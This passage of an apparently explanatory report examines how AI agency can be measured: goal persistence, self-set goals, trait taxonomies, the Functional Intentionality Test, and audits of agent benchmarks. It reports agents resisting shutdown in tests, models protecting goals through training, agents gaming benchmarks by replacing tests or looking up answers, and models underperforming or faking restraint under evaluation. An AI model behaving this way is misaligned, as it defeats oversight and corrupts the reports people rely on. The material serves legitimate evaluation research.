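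Perrier and Bennett trace the difficulty to the underlying models. A model has no access to earlier exchanges unless someone puts them back into its input. It may answer the same question differently when asked again, and a small change of wording can alter its plans. It also receives information about its surroundings only as text. If two sessions produce different aims, it is hard to say whether one agent changed its aims or there were two agents. Perrier and Bennett think that memory and tools reduce these problems without removing them, and they want developers to measure all four properties before, during and after deployment.

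After the tenth cycle, Szeider replaced the model behind each agent with another and asked the agent to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a mature human's). Grok 4's ratings averaged 1.0 when it had its own history and 9.3 when it inherited Claude Sonnet 4's. The ratings are poor evidence about experience, but they suggest that the "self" a model describes can depend more on the history it receives than on its weights.

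This supports Perrier and Bennett's point about the model alone, but an agent's scaffold can store a goal. People who lose their memory can carry on with a project by keeping a diary, and few would say that this makes the project any less theirs. Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much such a record can matter. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup of July 2026, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model did far better when the scaffold kept its reasoning and condensed older material. With GPT-6 Astra, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

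An agent probably doesn't need a permanent identity to set itself a goal. It could decide to write a poem, write it and stop, all within a minute. But the goal has to last long enough to guide some actions, and an observer needs to see it survive a few distractions before ruling out chance. How long it must last depends on the goal. The goal of writing the history of the town's shops, for example, would need to survive several restarts.

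GPT-5 gave itself a project in every run, but the project varied. It designed artefacts in one run and built a system for managing knowledge in another, and each goal lasted only as long as the agent's notes. Testers could test whether a goal persists by rewording the prompt, deleting the notes or swapping the model, then seeing whether the agent still pursues it.

### Goals that outlast the model

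Training is another way goals can persist. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so a model that acts in a certain way during training can in principle make its successors more likely to do the same, even without any memory of its own.

Suppose a model in training reasoned about this effect and tried to protect a goal that it believed its developers wanted. The goal wouldn't be self-set, since the model would attribute it to other people. Protecting it would be more like a subgoal that nobody requested. But the same reasoning would apply to a goal the model had chosen itself. This would also complicate the argument from identity, because a model could favour preserving a goal without expecting to survive itself. Researchers would need to check whether the model's behaviour changed, since a model can write such reasoning without acting on it.

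Tests of self-preservation are similarly hard to interpret. Testers usually put an agent in a simulated workplace, let it learn that somebody will shut it down, replace it or change its goals, and record whether it interferes. They compare this with runs in which no change is coming. An agent that interferes may value its own continuation, or it may only be trying to finish its task, which a shutdown would prevent. Testers can separate these explanations by telling the agent that a capable successor will complete the work. If it then accepts the shutdown, it was protecting the task. If it still resists after testers have also removed any instruction to keep running, it becomes more plausible that the agent has a goal of its own.

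None of Szeider's agents tried to continue beyond the session or asked for more abilities. They had few ways to pursue either goal, but they could have asked the operator for more time, and none did.

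## How the properties have been named and grouped

Testers can measure independence, time horizon, goal-directedness, initiative and self-set goals separately, but people often also want to know how agentic a system is overall. Researchers have proposed several lists of traits that are supposed to add up to agency. The lists overlap a good deal, though the same word can mean different things in different lists.

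### Five lists of traits

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) name four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, though they don't define agency itself. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person in between. The other two are long-term planning and goal-directedness, which here means acting as if built to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. For example, a more agentic system could review the literature on a subject given only the subject, whereas someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the text.

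*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, uses "agenticness" for how far a system can reach complicated goals in complicated settings, adapting as it goes and with little direct supervision. Its components are goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. The paper distinguishes agenticness from self-motivation, performance on a given task and generality. The distinction from generality is hard to maintain, because goal complexity depends partly on how wide a range of goals a system can achieve, so a more general model will nearly always score higher.

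In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung lists five properties: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without anyone's help), planning and intentionality (acting for reasons). Dung treats goal-directedness as the basic one. A robot that moved at random might run by itself and knock things over, but Dung wouldn't count it as an agent because its behaviour would serve no purpose.

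The four-part profile from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel covers autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, also uses "agenticness", but to mean the degree to which a system shows the traits commonly associated with an agent. Bent avoids "agency" because of its philosophical associations. The proposal responds to the use of "agent" for very different kinds of systems. For example, two papers at the same conference both had "agents" in their titles, but one was about language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other was about using reinforcement learning to train systems for games like hide and seek.

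Bent sets three entry requirements. An agent must change its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps and keep track of the state of things. Bent then rates each qualifying system as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is at the threshold level for environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour. It reaches the intermediate level for autonomy and temporal coherence (operating consistently over time) because it stores maps and remembers where its charger is. It does worst on learning and adaptation, since it can't improve with experience. Bent excludes old-fashioned expert systems partly because they don't learn, which is odd because learning isn't an entry requirement and the vacuum cleaner qualifies without it.

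The table shows which heading covers each trait in each proposal. A dash means that the trait has no clear place.

| Trait | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working without a person | Directness of impact | Independent execution | Autonomy, efficacy | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Affecting the world | Directness of impact | – | Efficacy | Efficacy | Environmental interaction |
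| Pursuing goals | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | Goal-directed behaviour |
| Planning ahead | Long-term planning | Environmental complexity | Planning | Goal complexity | Goal-directed behaviour |
| Working from loose instructions | Underspecification | – | – | Goal complexity | – |
| Handling the unexpected | – | Adaptability | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Autonomy, learning and adaptation |
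| Range of tasks | – | Goal complexity | – | Generality | – |
| Keeping track over time | – | – | – | – | Temporal coherence |
| Acting for reasons | – | – | Intentionality | – | – |

Every list includes working without a person, pursuing goals and planning. The meaning of "autonomy" varies most. Chan and colleagues avoid it as a heading because it combines things they want to keep separate, and they describe factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency. Dung considers a system minimally autonomous if it can start acting by itself, so a chatbot that waits for a prompt has no autonomy. A scaffold that ran the same model every half hour would apparently give it some autonomy. Bent emphasizes recovering from errors without help.

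None of the five lists has a heading for initiative, so someone could score a system on every trait in the table and still not know whether it would renew an expiring certificate unprompted. The lists give little attention to goals that a system sets for itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention them at the top of their scale of goal complexity, where an agent can generate its own goals without limit, while Shavit and colleagues generally assume that people set the goals. No list covers what Everitt and colleagues call goal-directedness, which is how fully a system uses the abilities it has.

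Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate efficacy from E.0 to E.5 by combining how much an agent can change with where it acts. The environment can be simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that the agent affects the real world only through people. Slight control over a physical environment gets the same rating (E.3) as complete control over a simulated one. None of the three environments fits the shop's order-system agent, which directly edits live code that real customers depend on but never touches a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel clearly mean to count such agents, because they give the example of an AI financial adviser that executes trades itself. The scheme seems to need a fourth environment for the common case of direct action on real computer systems.

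### Benchmarks under the five headings

In September 2026, Lassiter and Bent published a compendium that sorts existing metrics and benchmarks under Bent's five dimensions. It is a useful catalogue, but the sorting shows that the dimensions are only loosely separated.

The Tool Dexterity Index appears under both environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour. It gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. A measure of the text and tool calls an agent needs per completed task also appears twice, under goal-directed behaviour and under learning and adaptation. Planning metrics are under learning and adaptation, although Bent's definition of goal-directed behaviour includes planning.

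Some metrics also measure something other than the property they are listed under. The goal completion rate, under goal-directed behaviour, is the percentage of tasks an agent completes, so it doesn't distinguish having an ability from using it. Under autonomy, the most direct measure of independence is how often a supervisor has to step in, which the compendium lists as a safety metric.

Temporal coherence has the least evidence. One of its metrics, the hysteresis index, is supposed to show how well a system resists being pushed off course, and a low value is supposed to be a warning sign. The formula measures the distance between the system's internal states after it receives the same test input at two different times. A stable system would have a small distance and therefore a low value, which seems to be the reverse of the intended meaning. Lassiter and Bent themselves recommend that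 researchers build benchmarks for memory and awareness of state.

### Scoring intentionality

Courts infer what people intended from what they did. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose treating AI systems in a similar way, without assuming the systems are conscious. They worry that an agent may cause harm through a chain of actions that no developer or user chose, which leaves nobody with the state of mind the law requires for blame. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores five traits from 0 to 4. The table paraphrases three of the five steps on each scale.

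| Trait | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only reacts | Keeps a goal for a short time or in one context | Keeps its purposes across contexts |
| Foresight | Anticipates nothing | Identifies the direct results of its actions | Reliably compares several possible futures |
| Volition | Acts only when prompted | Starts simple subplans or asks for clarification | Directs itself across contexts |
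| Temporal commitment | Drops tasks at once | Reliably keeps up tasks of medium length | Persists despite deliberate disruption |
| Coherence | Contradicts itself | Is mostly consistent but sometimes breaks down | Reasons consistently across contexts |

The overall score is the plain average:

score = (purpose + foresight + volition + commitment + coherence) / 5

A score below 1 puts a system at intentionality level 0. Levels 1, 2 and 3 start at 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, and level 4 starts at 3.6. Systems at higher levels need closer oversight. For example, a hypothetical system that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer scores about 3.0, which puts it at level 3. The lawyer might then have to approve the key clauses, and the developer might limit how long the system stores earlier drafts.

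Chiappetta and Mahari call the test a proposal, not a validated benchmark. The thresholds are provisional, nobody has checked how well human raters agree, and a system might behave differently when tested.

The volition scale also treats choosing a subgoal, noticing a user's unstated need and choosing a goal of one's own as degrees of one property, though they are different things. At its lower steps an agent fills small gaps and starts subplans, and at the top it directs itself. An agent that compiles a history of the town's shops while orders pile up might therefore score higher for volition than one that quietly renews the certificate.

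Like "autonomy", "intentionality" has no settled meaning. Dung thinks it requires beliefs, and probably the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them, which is far more demanding than anything in the test. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treats an intention as a commitment that rules out some options in advance, and a desire as only a preference. On that view, giving an agent more tools doesn't make it more of an agent. More tools do increase its efficacy, so the two approaches would disagree about an agent that had just received access to the payment account.

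### Lists that start from minds

A tester could also start with the abilities that psychologists study in animals and children. One taxonomy of this kind was designed to let testers measure the capacities behind dangerous behaviour without asking a model to carry it out. It groups agency under "selfhood", with survival instinct, self-awareness, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), the pursuit of wealth and power, and tool use. The other groups are social, physical, reasoning and knowledge, and memory and time.

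These selfhood traits plausibly belong together in an animal, because evolution favoured creatures that kept themselves alive. A language model has no such history and can use a calculator expertly without caring whether it continues to exist, so grouping tool use with survival instinct is odd. Long-term planning, which every list in the earlier table includes, is under memory and time rather than selfhood. Starting from animals can also leave out abilities more characteristic of models, such as recognising an author from a passage of text.

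Another proposal breaks goal-directed agency into six abilities and describes what a system would be like without each of them.

| Ability | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands the world but has no place for itself in its picture |
| Planning | Considers only a few kinds of action, such as answering the next subquestion |
| Consequentialism | Chooses actions by rule, whatever the results |
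| Scale | Cares only about what happens nearby or soon |
| Coherence | Works at cross purposes with itself |
| Flexibility | Sticks to its first plan when circumstances change |

Each ability comes in degrees. A calculator probably has none of them, while a satnav is slightly consequentialist because it reroutes drivers around traffic. The list also applies to groups. A team of agents could be coherent even if no member was much of an agent alone, or could lack coherence because its members had learned to compete.

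These six abilities are more specific than "selfhood", and a test for each is easier to imagine. "Scale" is especially useful because it distinguishes an agent that plans well for tonight's orders from one that cares how the shop is doing in ten years. None of the five lists in the earlier table clearly separates how far ahead an agent can plan from how far ahead it cares about outcomes.

### What would make a grouping right

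People have defended groupings of traits on at least four grounds, and a grouping can succeed on one and fail on the others.

Researchers may group traits because their definitions overlap. Dung, for example, argues that autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality all presuppose goals. Such a claim can be checked without an experiment, but it doesn't establish much about which traits occur together. Dung holds that the four are otherwise independent, so a system could in principle be high on any one of them and low on the rest.

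The traits may share a cause. An agent trained to act in a complicated, changing world will generally do better if it plans further ahead, weighs consequences and adapts, so one kind of training could produce all three. A model that only learns to answer questions might become extremely knowledgeable without developing these traits. Researchers can test for a shared cause by training copies of a model on one trait and checking whether another changes too. Levy and colleagues came close to this when they trained a small model to ask better questions. It still usually failed to stop when it had everything it needed, though asking and stopping seem like closely related skills.

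A third ground for grouping the traits is that scores on them rise and fall together across models. Psychologists would ask this of a personality trait, but hardly anyone has checked it for agency. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed works on the subject and classed only one as empirical. That isn't surprising in a literature about law and policy, but it suggests that the definitions policymakers read rest mostly on argument and earlier definitions.

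Finally, a grouping may help someone make a decision. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, uses the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues to describe what it covers and declines to choose among definitions of "agent". That seems fine for a catalogue, since the traits need only be useful to look at together. For example, an owner might want to see an agent's spending limit next to its tendency to act unasked, even though one is a permission and the other a propensity, because an agent with a high limit and a strong tendency to act unasked can lose a lot of money overnight.

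Arguments about the "right" list of properties often use evidence for one kind of claim to support another. A list's usefulness to a regulator is not evidence that its properties share a cause, and people who average the properties into a score are usually assuming that they rise together.

### Testing whether traits rise together

Suppose a tester measures how often six models finish long repairs, act on unstated needs, and correctly do nothing on quiet nights. The numbers are invented.

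| Model | Long repairs finished | Unstated needs acted on | Quiet nights left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| C | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| D | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| E | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| F | 80% | 70% | 60% |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means two scores rise together in a straight line. Long repairs and unstated needs correlate at 0.90. Quiet nights correlate at 0 with long repairs and at −0.20 with unstated needs.

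With dozens of tests, the tester would have too many correlations to compare by eye. Factor analysis is a way to find a few underlying quantities that would explain them. Here, a related method called principal component analysis gives one quantity that accounts for 64% of the variation. It has a correlation of 0.96 with long repairs and 0.98 with unstated needs, but only −0.21 with quiet nights. A second quantity accounts for 33% and reflects quiet nights almost entirely. The tester might conclude that finishing long tasks and noticing needs belong together, while restraint is separate.

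Suppose that one developer made A, B and C, and another made D, E and F. Within each developer's models, the correlation between long repairs and unstated needs is zero. The 0.90 arises entirely because the second developer's models are better at both. In effect the tester has two data points, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

Even six unrelated models would be weak evidence, since the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.33 to 0.99. Real models are often related, because successive versions from one developer share data and training methods, and some developers train their models on another model's outputs. The correlations between initiative and ordinary benchmarks are based on 16 models, which is a better sample than six, but any models that share a developer provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

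Newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, so most pairs of tests will correlate even if they share nothing beyond general ability. Comparing models of similar general ability would show whether two traits still rise together. Scores can also correlate because they share a metric. If a company averaged the metrics under each of Bent's headings, its scores for environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour would tend to rise together partly because both include the Tool Dexterity Index.

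Similar average scores on two tests also don't show that the tests belong in the same group. Models could average 50% on both even if those that did best on one did worst on the other. The taxonomy with the selfhood group nonetheless cites similar performance within each group as a sign that the groups are natural.

### The case for one score

A single score lets a company with 200 agents rank them and decide which to inspect first. It is also easy to track over time, and it stops a developer from advertising only the trait on which its product looks safe. If the traits turned out to rise together, averaging them would lose little information and would even out the errors in the separate tests.

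The order-system agent shows what can go wrong if they don't. The table lists invented Functional Intentionality Test scores for the agent as it is now and after each of two changes. In one, the owner lets it schedule its own jobs. In the other, she gives it a better model and changes nothing else.

| Trait | Now | Schedules its own jobs | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Foresight | 1 | 1 | 2 |
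| Volition | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Temporal commitment | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Coherence | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Average** | **2.4** | **2.8** | **3.0** |
| **Level** | **2** | **2** | **3** |

The agent that schedules its own jobs now starts many kinds of tasks whose consequences it can't foresee, yet it stays at level 2. The agent with the better model is more consistent and predicts further ahead, and it moves up to level 3, where it needs closer oversight, although most owners would worry more about the agent that schedules its own jobs.

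Chiappetta and Mahari could fairly reply that more capable agents deserve more scrutiny too. They also recommend looking at the traits separately, and suggest limiting the work an agent starts on its own when its volition and commitment are high but its foresight is low. That is good advice, but following it requires the five individual scores, which the average doesn't show.

Different weights wouldn't solve this. If volition counted double, the two changed agents would average 3.0 and 2.8, and their order would reverse. Someone has to choose the weights, and the idea of agency doesn't determine what they should be.

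### The case for a profile

A profile reports the traits separately. Chai and Railton recommend thinking in several dimensions instead of looking for one canonical definition, and most of the proposals above do the same. Dung adds that one system can still be said to have more agency than another, but only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By that rule, both changed versions of the shop agent have more of what the test measures than the original, but neither has more than the other.

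Here is an invented profile of the unchanged agent, with each property in its own units.

| Property | Result | What the owner might do |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No human involvement from seven in the evening to eight in the morning | Read the log every morning |
| Time horizon | 6 hours at 50% success, 1.2 hours at 80% | Send longer repairs to an engineer |
| Goal-directedness | 0.7, mostly because it skips the final check | Require the check |
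| Initiative | Acted on 6 of 8 unstated needs and left 11 of 12 quiet nights alone | Leave it as it is |
| Self-set goals | None seen in 20 nights | Keep watching |
| Permission | May restart programs and edit code, but not issue refunds | Consider small refunds |

The owner can act on nearly every row of the profile, but from a score of 2.4 she would learn only that she should be moderately worried. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model could have a very different profile with other tools or in other surroundings.

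Someone using profiles to rank 200 agents would still need a rule. One option is to set a limit for each row and inspect any agent that exceeds one, so that a good result on coherence can't offset a reckless amount of volition. The limits would be a matter of judgement, but they would be visible. There is also always another trait to add to a profile, and correlations between rows would help show which are redundant.

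On present evidence, the profile is the better default. A single score is reasonable when its users can say what decision it is for and why they chose its weights.

### Is agency a quantity at all?

Some social scientists think both formats start from a mistake. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, argue that agency is something people attribute to one another rather than a property inside an individual, and that the attribution depends on who is watching and who will have to answer for what happened. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". They note that the grammar of some languages marks the active participant in an event, which gives researchers direct evidence of whom speakers treat as an agent. They also cite a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others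 didn't.

On this view, turning a quality into a number turns a question about a relationship ("who do we hold responsible for this?") into a fact about a product ("it scores 2.4"). Its proponents cite Chan and colleagues and Shavit and colleagues as examples of this mistake. They worry that if the public comes to believe that AI systems have more and more agency, companies may find it easier to blame the systems for harm.

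Chan and colleagues anticipated part of this. They insist that attributing agency to a system takes no responsibility away from people, and they compare this to an employer's liability for careless hiring. They also fear that anyone who rules out machine agency altogether won't notice when people hand their own agency over to machines.

The objection is strongest against a single score for agency. Such a score has no obvious unit, and people may mistake a choice of weights for a discovery about the system. It could even work against its makers' aims. Chiappetta and Mahari want to keep responsibility with people, but a company in court might cite its product's official intentionality level of 4 to shift blame onto the product.

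The social scientists' objection is much weaker against the separate measurements. Whether an agent can finish a six-hour repair doesn't depend on whether anybody regards it as an agent. Independence does describe a relationship, because it is measured by what people did during a run. Testers also have to decide what counts as help, as the dispute over a typed "yes" showed, and the social scientists are right that such decisions are partly about who should answer for the result. A profile can show what the agent was able and allowed to do, but it can't establish who is to blame for charging the eleven customers twice.

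## Why these benchmarks are less mature than others

The rows in a profile like the shop agent's are not equally trustworthy, though the format can make them look that way. METR has paid people to attempt most of its tasks, and outsiders have reanalysed the results. But the row for self-set goals records only that nobody noticed the agent setting itself a goal in 20 nights.

### Six criteria for maturity

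A mature benchmark meets six checkable criteria. Researchers agree on its construct, the property it is supposed to measure. Its scoring is reliable, so good work passes, bad work fails and rescoring gives the same result. People have attempted the tasks, which provides a human baseline. Different groups have used it repeatedly. There is evidence that its scores predict how systems behave in use. Finally, the best score is far enough below the maximum that the benchmark can still separate the strongest models.

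Contested definitions and limited validation are common across language-model benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 of them from leading conferences. Of the definitions it found, 47.8% were contested. Only 32.4% of the articles compared models with a human baseline, 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

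The table rates the tests of four properties alongside SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark whose tasks are bugs reported in real open-source projects. Automatic tests check the agent's fixes.

| Criterion | SWE-bench Verified | Long tasks | Goal-directedness | Initiative | Self-set goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed construct | Yes | Mostly | Rival definitions | Disputed at the edges | Disputed |
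| Reliable scoring | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, for block towers | Varies, often by a model judge | No scoring rule |
| Human baseline | Human-written fixes | Yes, but few for the longest tasks | None | Hardly any | None |
| Use by different groups | Very wide | Some | Each group has its own test | Each group has its own test | One small study |
| Evidence about behaviour in use | Weak | Some, showing a large gap | None | Very little | None |
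| Room above the best score | Little | Little before November 2026 | Unknown for current models | A lot | No top score |

SWE-bench Verified is the best of these benchmarks overall, but its tests accept some wrong fixes, and the strongest models have little room left to improve on it. METR's suite has better data on human performance. Models have the most room to improve on tests of initiative, though some of their low scores reflect problems with the tests.

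The gap narrowed quickly in 2025 and 2026. At the start of 2025, METR hadn't yet published its time horizon measure, and no measure of goal-directedness accounted for a language model's capabilities. By late 2026, several groups had built tests of initiative, some of which penalise needless action. METR (2026) added long tasks to its suite and moved its tests to Inspect, a widely used open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Tests of self-set goals improved little. ARC-AGI-3 has exact scoring and good human baselines, but it tests only whether a model can discover a goal, and the best models have saturated it.

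Older benchmarks have also lost some of their value. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from astronomy to law. OpenAI's scores rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 90.2% in 2025, and AI companies then stopped reporting MMLU results. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating.

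### What audits of agent benchmarks have found

Tests of ordinary agent abilities also have serious faults, so some of the immaturity has nothing to do with autonomy. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) developed a checklist based on two kinds of validity and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can do the task only by having the ability being tested, and outcome validity if a passing result means the agent really did the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

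TAU-bench, one of these benchmarks, tests whether an agent can change bookings for simulated airline customers. 38% of the airline tasks are intentionally impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, which is higher than the score of an agent based on GPT-4o. The balanced score for initiative avoids this problem.

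Errors in these benchmarks can raise or lower scores. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, an agent could replace the tests with trivial ones and score 100% without doing the work. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

The audits of 2026 covered far more tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major flaws, which make a task unsolvable, in 13.2% of mathematics tasks, 14.1% of coding tasks, 20.6% of agent and tool-use tasks and 42.2% of safety tasks. The agent makes mistakes, and on three benchmarks with lists of known faults, only 41% to 58% of its findings closely matched a listed fault, although some of the others were probably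 real faults that nobody had listed. The order of the fields is probably more reliable than the exact rates. Removing the tasks with issues raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10%.

Other auditors tried to cheat on the benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team's agent scored 100% on six of the eight without solving any tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) lists 219 distinct flaws in agent benchmarks. Patches stopped the original exploits, but a new search found others where the benchmark's design was at fault. These results show how much an agent could gain by cheating, but they don't show how inflated published scores are. After the makers of ScienceAgentBench repaired it, the five scores listed in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) changed by two points or less, and one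 of them fell.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) was an attempt to standardize agent testing. It tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. The scores did not reflect some of the behaviour found in the logs, where some agents looked up a benchmark's answers online and some booked flights with the wrong credit card. An agent scores zero on web benchmarks whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's card number.

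HAL had errors of its own. On TAU-bench, its general-purpose scaffold appeared to be 13 points worse than one written for the benchmark. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that the grader ran only when a conversation ended in certain ways. The general scaffold often ended conversations differently, so the grader checked only 51% of its runs and HAL recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded those runs by the same rules, the two scaffolds tied. HAL's maintainers confirmed this and two other errors within five weeks and added warnings, but the old numbers are still on the leaderboard. Liu points out that a question-answering test compares an answer with a reference once, which leaves far fewer places where such an error could go unnoticed.

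Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that testers should study what agents did as well as whether they passed. That seems right, but the logs have to be accurate. Liu found that 68% of 2,334 public TAU-bench records attributed to the agent actions that the grader had performed while checking the answer. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet the log showed the complete correct solution. A tester who used such logs to measure initiative would credit agents with actions they didn't take.

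### No agreed definition

In October 2025, the Brookings Institution and two universities held a workshop where more than 40 experts discussed how to evaluate agents. The recap, *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), reports no consensus on what "agentic AI" means. Some definitions emphasise tool use, others the capacity to perceive, plan and act, and others continual learning.

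But researchers don't agree on a definition of reasoning either, and it has many well-used benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of the same ability, such as reasoning, were often no more alike than rankings on tests of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge. Most of these tests put the models in a similar order, so a vague definition does little practical damage. Safety benchmarks with the same label, however, often ranked models quite differently, so the choice of definition affects which model looks safest.

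Desai and colleagues excluded multi-turn tests, so their results don't directly cover agents. Initiative seems closer to the safety case, though. On ProactBench, the model that was best at one kind of unstated need did poorly at another. Disagreement about definitions therefore probably harms these benchmarks more than tests of reasoning. Tabassi and colleagues advise describing systems along dimensions such as autonomy and goal-directedness instead of waiting for agreement on one definition.

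### No single right answer

A program can check a sum, but there are several good ways to deal with an expiring certificate, and shop owners would disagree about which is best. Levy and colleagues' two raters often disagreed about which of two questions was better. The flaw rates that Wang and colleagues report also tend to be higher where grading is complicated. In safety benchmarks, about half of the problems concerned grading. Wang and colleagues excluded benchmarks with inherently subjective scoring, so tests that depend on judgement could be even more flawed.

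Answers that a grader can verify don't guarantee a good test, however. Every medical benchmark in the same audit had such answers, but 41.5% of the medical tasks had major flaws. Some tests of traits also have exact scores, such as the height of a tower or the share of needs that an agent found in a need graph. Testers can often get an exact score by measuring a narrower version of the trait, as with need graphs, but the result applies only to that version.

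### Scores that belong to the whole system

An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its model. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 to run GPT-5 in one scaffold and $1,577 to run Claude Sonnet 4 in another, and the two scores differed by two points. Claude models did better in the expensive scaffold and OpenAI's models did better in the cheap one, so neither scaffold ranks the models neutrally.

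Coding benchmark scores also depend on the scaffold, but these benchmarks matured anyway because testers can use the same scaffold for every model. This doesn't work for measuring independence, because the scaffold includes the rules about when an agent must stop and ask. Using the same rules for every model would determine in advance much of the behavior the test is supposed to measure.

Tests of initiative also depend on the user, whose wishes determine whether an action helps or oversteps. Simulated users make a test repeatable, but Tabassi and colleagues consider current simulations a poor substitute for people.

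### Long and costly runs

METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. With METR's usual four people, a task would cost $32,000, and few experienced programmers can take four weeks off work to attempt it. METR also says it measures some models late, or not at all, because its capacity is limited. More money wouldn't solve everything, since models had partly saturated MirrorCode, a suite of long tasks, before METR and the research group Epoch AI finished building it.

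Running the agents can also be expensive. HAL skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on the web-browsing benchmark because the runs would have cost about $20,000.

Cost explains why METR struggles to measure the strongest models, but not why so few groups measure goal-directedness. The tests that researchers have repeated least, such as the blocks experiment and Szeider's 18 runs of agents without a task, are cheap to run.

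### Behaviour that changes under test

Arghal and colleagues warn that models may deceive their testers or underperform during an evaluation, perhaps to avoid modification or oversight. In a test of ability, this can only make a model look less able than it is, because it can't fake a correct proof. Restraint, however, is easy to fake. If an agent leaves the shop's payment account alone because it has worked out that the money is pretend, its log will look the same as that of an agent that would never touch the account. Good and bad scores are therefore both open to doubt in a test of propensity.

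Behaviour also varies for more ordinary reasons. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents' results on the same task were only modestly consistent between runs, and that many models still reacted to superficial changes in the wording of instructions. Reliability had improved only a little over 24 months, even though the models had become much more capable.

Evaluators can measure an ability by averaging over several runs, but they need many more to measure a rare propensity. If an agent sets itself a goal on one night in 50, an owner who watches for 20 nights has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of never seeing it. She would need about 150 nights for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

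### Demand for finished tasks

Zhu and colleagues chose their ten benchmarks from a list of those that leading AI developers used or that had won awards at academic conferences. Five test software engineering, three test how well agents work in an environment such as a website, one tests cybersecurity and one tests general assistance. None was built to measure goal-directedness or initiative. Lassiter and Bent found no standard set of tests for agents' traits before they made their own. Developers can sell an agent that repairs software, but few customers ask about its goal-directedness or initiative.

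A benchmark can become established without commercial demand. METR is a nonprofit, and its time horizon became the best-known of these measures. Popularity can also make a benchmark less useful. Tabassi and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Still, widely used benchmarks get more scrutiny. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 proposed repairs to 22 of its tasks without having seen Wang and colleagues' audit, and OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified internally because checks had shown its grading to be unreliable. Tests of initiative may soon get similar attention, since an assistant that notices a delayed flight is an obvious product.

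### Tests as training targets

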